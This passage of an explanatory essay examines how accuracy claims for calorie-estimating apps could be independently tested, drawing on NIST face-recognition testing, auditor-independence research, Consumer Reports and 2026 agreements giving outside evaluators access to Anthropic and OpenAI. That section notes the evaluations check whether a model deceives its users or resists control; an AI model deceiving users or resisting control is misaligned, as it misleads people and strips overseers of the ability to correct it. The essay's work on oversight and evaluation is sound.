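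Even a maker that never trains on the photos can overfit by trying again and again. Suppose the size of an app's error varies from meal to meal with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. On 150 meals, the measured average is then uncertain by about

$$\frac{20}{\sqrt{150}} \approx 1.6 \text{ points}$$

If a company tests ten equally good versions, the lowest measured error will be about 1.5 times this amount, or some 2.5 points, below the true error by luck alone. The gain is smaller if the versions make similar errors on the same meals. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) documented this practice on Chatbot Arena, a site that ranks chatbots by users' votes. Meta privately tested 27 versions of its models there before it released Llama 4.

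A withheld test set solves most of this problem. The tester keeps the photos and food weights private, runs each product on the photos, and publishes only the scores. Makers then can't train on the test photos, and if the tester also limits how often each company may enter, they can't keep entering until they get a good score by chance.

### How NIST tests face recognition

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has run a test of this kind for face recognition continuously since 2017, after a series of one-off rounds. Developers from any country can submit an algorithm for free. They supply compiled software, which NIST runs on its own computers against millions of photos that it doesn't release, including visa photos and police mugshots. NIST publishes the error rates under each developer's name and adds new entries as they arrive, but limits how often a developer may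 submit.

NIST's tests produced information that the makers had little reason to advertise. In 2019 NIST compared 189 algorithms from 99 developers across demographic groups. When deciding whether two photos showed the same person, many of the algorithms wrongly matched Asian and African American faces 10 to 100 times as often as white ones, depending on the algorithm. NIST also found that the failure rate for searches of a photo database fell from 4% in 2014 to 0.2% in 2018, using the best algorithm in each year. The FTC could draw on such results when it challenged IntelliVision's accuracy claim.

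NIST's testing also has limits. Entry is voluntary, and the algorithm a company submits may not be the one it sells. NIST also tests software on stored photos, so its figures don't show how well the software works when a shop installs a cheap camera in a dark corner. Similarly, testing calorie apps on stored photos would miss the errors that occur when users forget to photograph some of their food.

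Copying the arrangement for food would be easier in one way, because NIST already sells laboratories jars of peanut butter with a certified composition for checking the equipment they use to analyse food. Weighing a few hundred meals and photographing them on ordinary phones, from the angles people actually use, would be a modest extension of that work.

It would be harder in another way. NIST runs face-recognition developers' software on its own machines, but a calorie app sends photos to the company's servers, so the first test would give the maker the photos. A tester could reduce this problem by using ordinary paid accounts that the company can't recognise, mixing the test photos with others, and retiring some test photos after each round. At 200 meals per round, a set of 1,000 would last five rounds before the tester needed new ones.

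A government laboratory must also have the money and be willing to do the testing. The NIH team tested four commercial apps in one project, but no public body has taken on such testing permanently, and any agency that did would depend on its next budget.

### Testers who work for a fee or for subscribers

A company can quickly get an accuracy figure under another organization's name by hiring a laboratory. But a tester who wants more work has a reason to please the client, a danger IPVM found in Evolv's dealings with NCS⁴.

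Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues measured that danger in a field experiment (*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors*, 2013). Factories in the Indian state of Gujarat had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. The auditors reported that 7% of factories broke the limit for particulates, but 59% actually did. For a random selection of factories, the researchers assigned the auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central pool, and had other technicians repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory complied, and the factories went on to pollute less.

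The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show how much of the gain came from the payment alone. It does show that industry can fund honest testing if the company being tested can't choose the tester. App makers could pay a flat fee into a similar pool, and a professional society could pick the laboratory.

Customers can also pay for testing. Consumer Reports, a US nonprofit founded in 1936, gets its money largely from subscriptions, carries no advertising and buys the products it tests from ordinary shops. In December 2016 it declined to recommend Apple's new MacBook Pro laptops because their battery life in its tests ranged from under four hours to more than 19. Apple found that Consumer Reports had switched on a browser setting meant for web developers, which triggered a software bug. Apple fixed the bug, Consumer Reports repeated the test, and in January 2017 it recommended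 the laptops.

Both sides benefited from that episode. The tester had used a setting that few customers would, the maker had a real bug, and neither would have found out about these problems without a published result and a retest. But a subscriber-funded organisation has to choose tests that subscribers want to read about. A laptop costing over $1,000 gets more attention than an app costing a few dollars a month, and people who read the results elsewhere for free don't help pay for the tests.

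### How long a result lasts

A test result applies only to the version that the researchers tested. Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023), in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, gave GPT-4 the same questions in March and June 2023. Its accuracy at telling prime numbers from composite ones fell from 84% to 51%, partly because the later version was less likely to follow an instruction to reason step by step. GPT-3.5 improved on the same task. A calorie app built on a model like these can become more or less accurate when the supplier replaces the model, even if the app's maker changes no code.

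The same caution applies when a product improves. It would be unfair to judge Epic's second sepsis model by outside results for its first, or to use the 2024 Sydney test to judge the current version of Lose It!, which has since added automatic photo estimates.

No single validity period, such as two years, suits evidence about both the software's errors and the user's. The software's errors can change with every update. People's tendency to forget to log snacks probably changes much more slowly, unless an update alters how the app reminds them. A study of daily use could therefore stay informative about users for years, while its figure for the app's total error might be out of date within months.

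The quick part is cheap to renew. To find out whether an update has changed the average error, a maker can run the same photos through both versions and compare the errors meal by meal. If these differences have a standard deviation $s$, the number of meals that gives an 80% chance of detecting a change of $\delta$ is about

$$n \approx 7.85\left(\frac{s}{\delta}\right)^2$$

With $s$ at 20 percentage points and $\delta$ at 5, the test needs about 126 meals, and a company can rerun it before each release. If an accuracy claim gave the version tested and the date of the test, customers could see when the company had stopped rerunning it. The FTC's Workado order requires timely evidence but doesn't set an interval for retesting.

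### What AI companies have agreed with outside evaluators

The most closely watched arrangements for outside testing of AI in 2026 are those at Anthropic and OpenAI. They cover safety, such as whether a model deceives its users or resists control, not advertised accuracy. They are still useful here because they put the terms between a maker and its tester in writing.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its post about the results (METR, 2026). In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that outside evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and days later OpenAI promised them "editorial independence". Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026) then reported that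 both companies had been seeking significant control over what evaluators could publish, because they feared for their trade secrets. One proposal was to have company employees watch the evaluators at work.

In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that a METR team would get access like an employee's and would publish its own risk assessments. Anthropic also said that evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they evaluate. The team has six members, and Anthropic can't veto their conclusions (Boero, *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, 2026), but it can require redactions of certain sensitive findings (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*, 2026).

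Those redactions mattered in November, when METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help competitors. METR had the right to disclose this, and it listed the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Readers therefore know roughly what evidence is missing, but not whether it would persuade them.

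*Our first phase of embedded assessments* (OpenAI, November 2026) names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as OpenAI's evaluators. They publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out the terms for Transluce, a nonprofit research laboratory. Transluce staff, approved by OpenAI, will spend six weeks reviewing the company's tests of model behavior. Transluce accepts no payment, but OpenAI covers the computing costs. Transluce keeps editorial control of its report, but it can't publish results on models that OpenAI uses only internally. A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will get the full version. Transluce will also disclose which requests for access OpenAI refused.

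Apollo Research negotiated a similar right, which it calls "meta-transparency", to explain the conditions and limits of its work, according to *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Critics think the access is too narrow. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, complained in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that none of the evaluators can read OpenAI's internal messages and only two of the four groups seem free to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such work and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the evaluators.

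Funding is also unsettled. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, reported that Anthropic is paying the consulting firm Accenture to evaluate it, though Anthropic says pooled or government funding would be better. In *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Anthropic said that both companies expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years. Accenture also earns money by helping businesses adopt AI, so besides its interest in its client, it has an interest in businesses trusting the technology. If independence means that the maker doesn't pay the testers and can't withhold their results, Accenture fails on payment, while Transluce passes on payment but only partly on publication.

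To check whether a calorie app counts the calories in a lasagne correctly, a tester needs only a subscription and a weighed lasagne, not access to the company's offices or internal messages. The results contain no trade secrets, so the maker has no good reason to ask for redactions. The rule worth copying is that testers disclose their terms, including who paid, what the company refused and whether it changed the report.

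### A division of labour

Developers could agree to test every release on a public set of weighed meals, since this costs little and they can start immediately. They would publish the bias and typical error in kilocalories, along with the app version and the date. They would still be free to sell a quick estimate as a quick estimate, which is the part of their case that deserves protection. They would probably resist a pass mark, and no agreed one exists for ordinary weight-loss apps.

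Nutrition researchers are the right people to write the test method, and they would want to. Professional societies could choose the test meals and set acceptable margins of error for particular uses, starting with insulin dosing. University groups would continue to run the slow studies with doubly labelled water. Researchers would probably not accept the developers' own figures as validation, so someone else has to hold a private set of meals and run the apps on it, perhaps once or twice a year. NIST would be a good choice in the United States. A consumer organisation could do it anywhere, funded by a flat fee from the industry or by its subscribers.

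Consumer-protection authorities could compare a company's advertisements with its published results and the private test, without weighing any food themselves, and ask for the company's records where these disagree. This would fit the FTC's existing rule and make a case much cheaper to bring than one that starts with an unexplained claim of "90%" accuracy.

The three groups would still disagree about companies that advertise no accuracy figure. The FTC's rule doesn't cover them, and developers would say it shouldn't, while researchers would want the apps tested anyway if patients use them. A tester with an ordinary subscription doesn't need the maker's consent, so it could test those apps and publish the results under their names.
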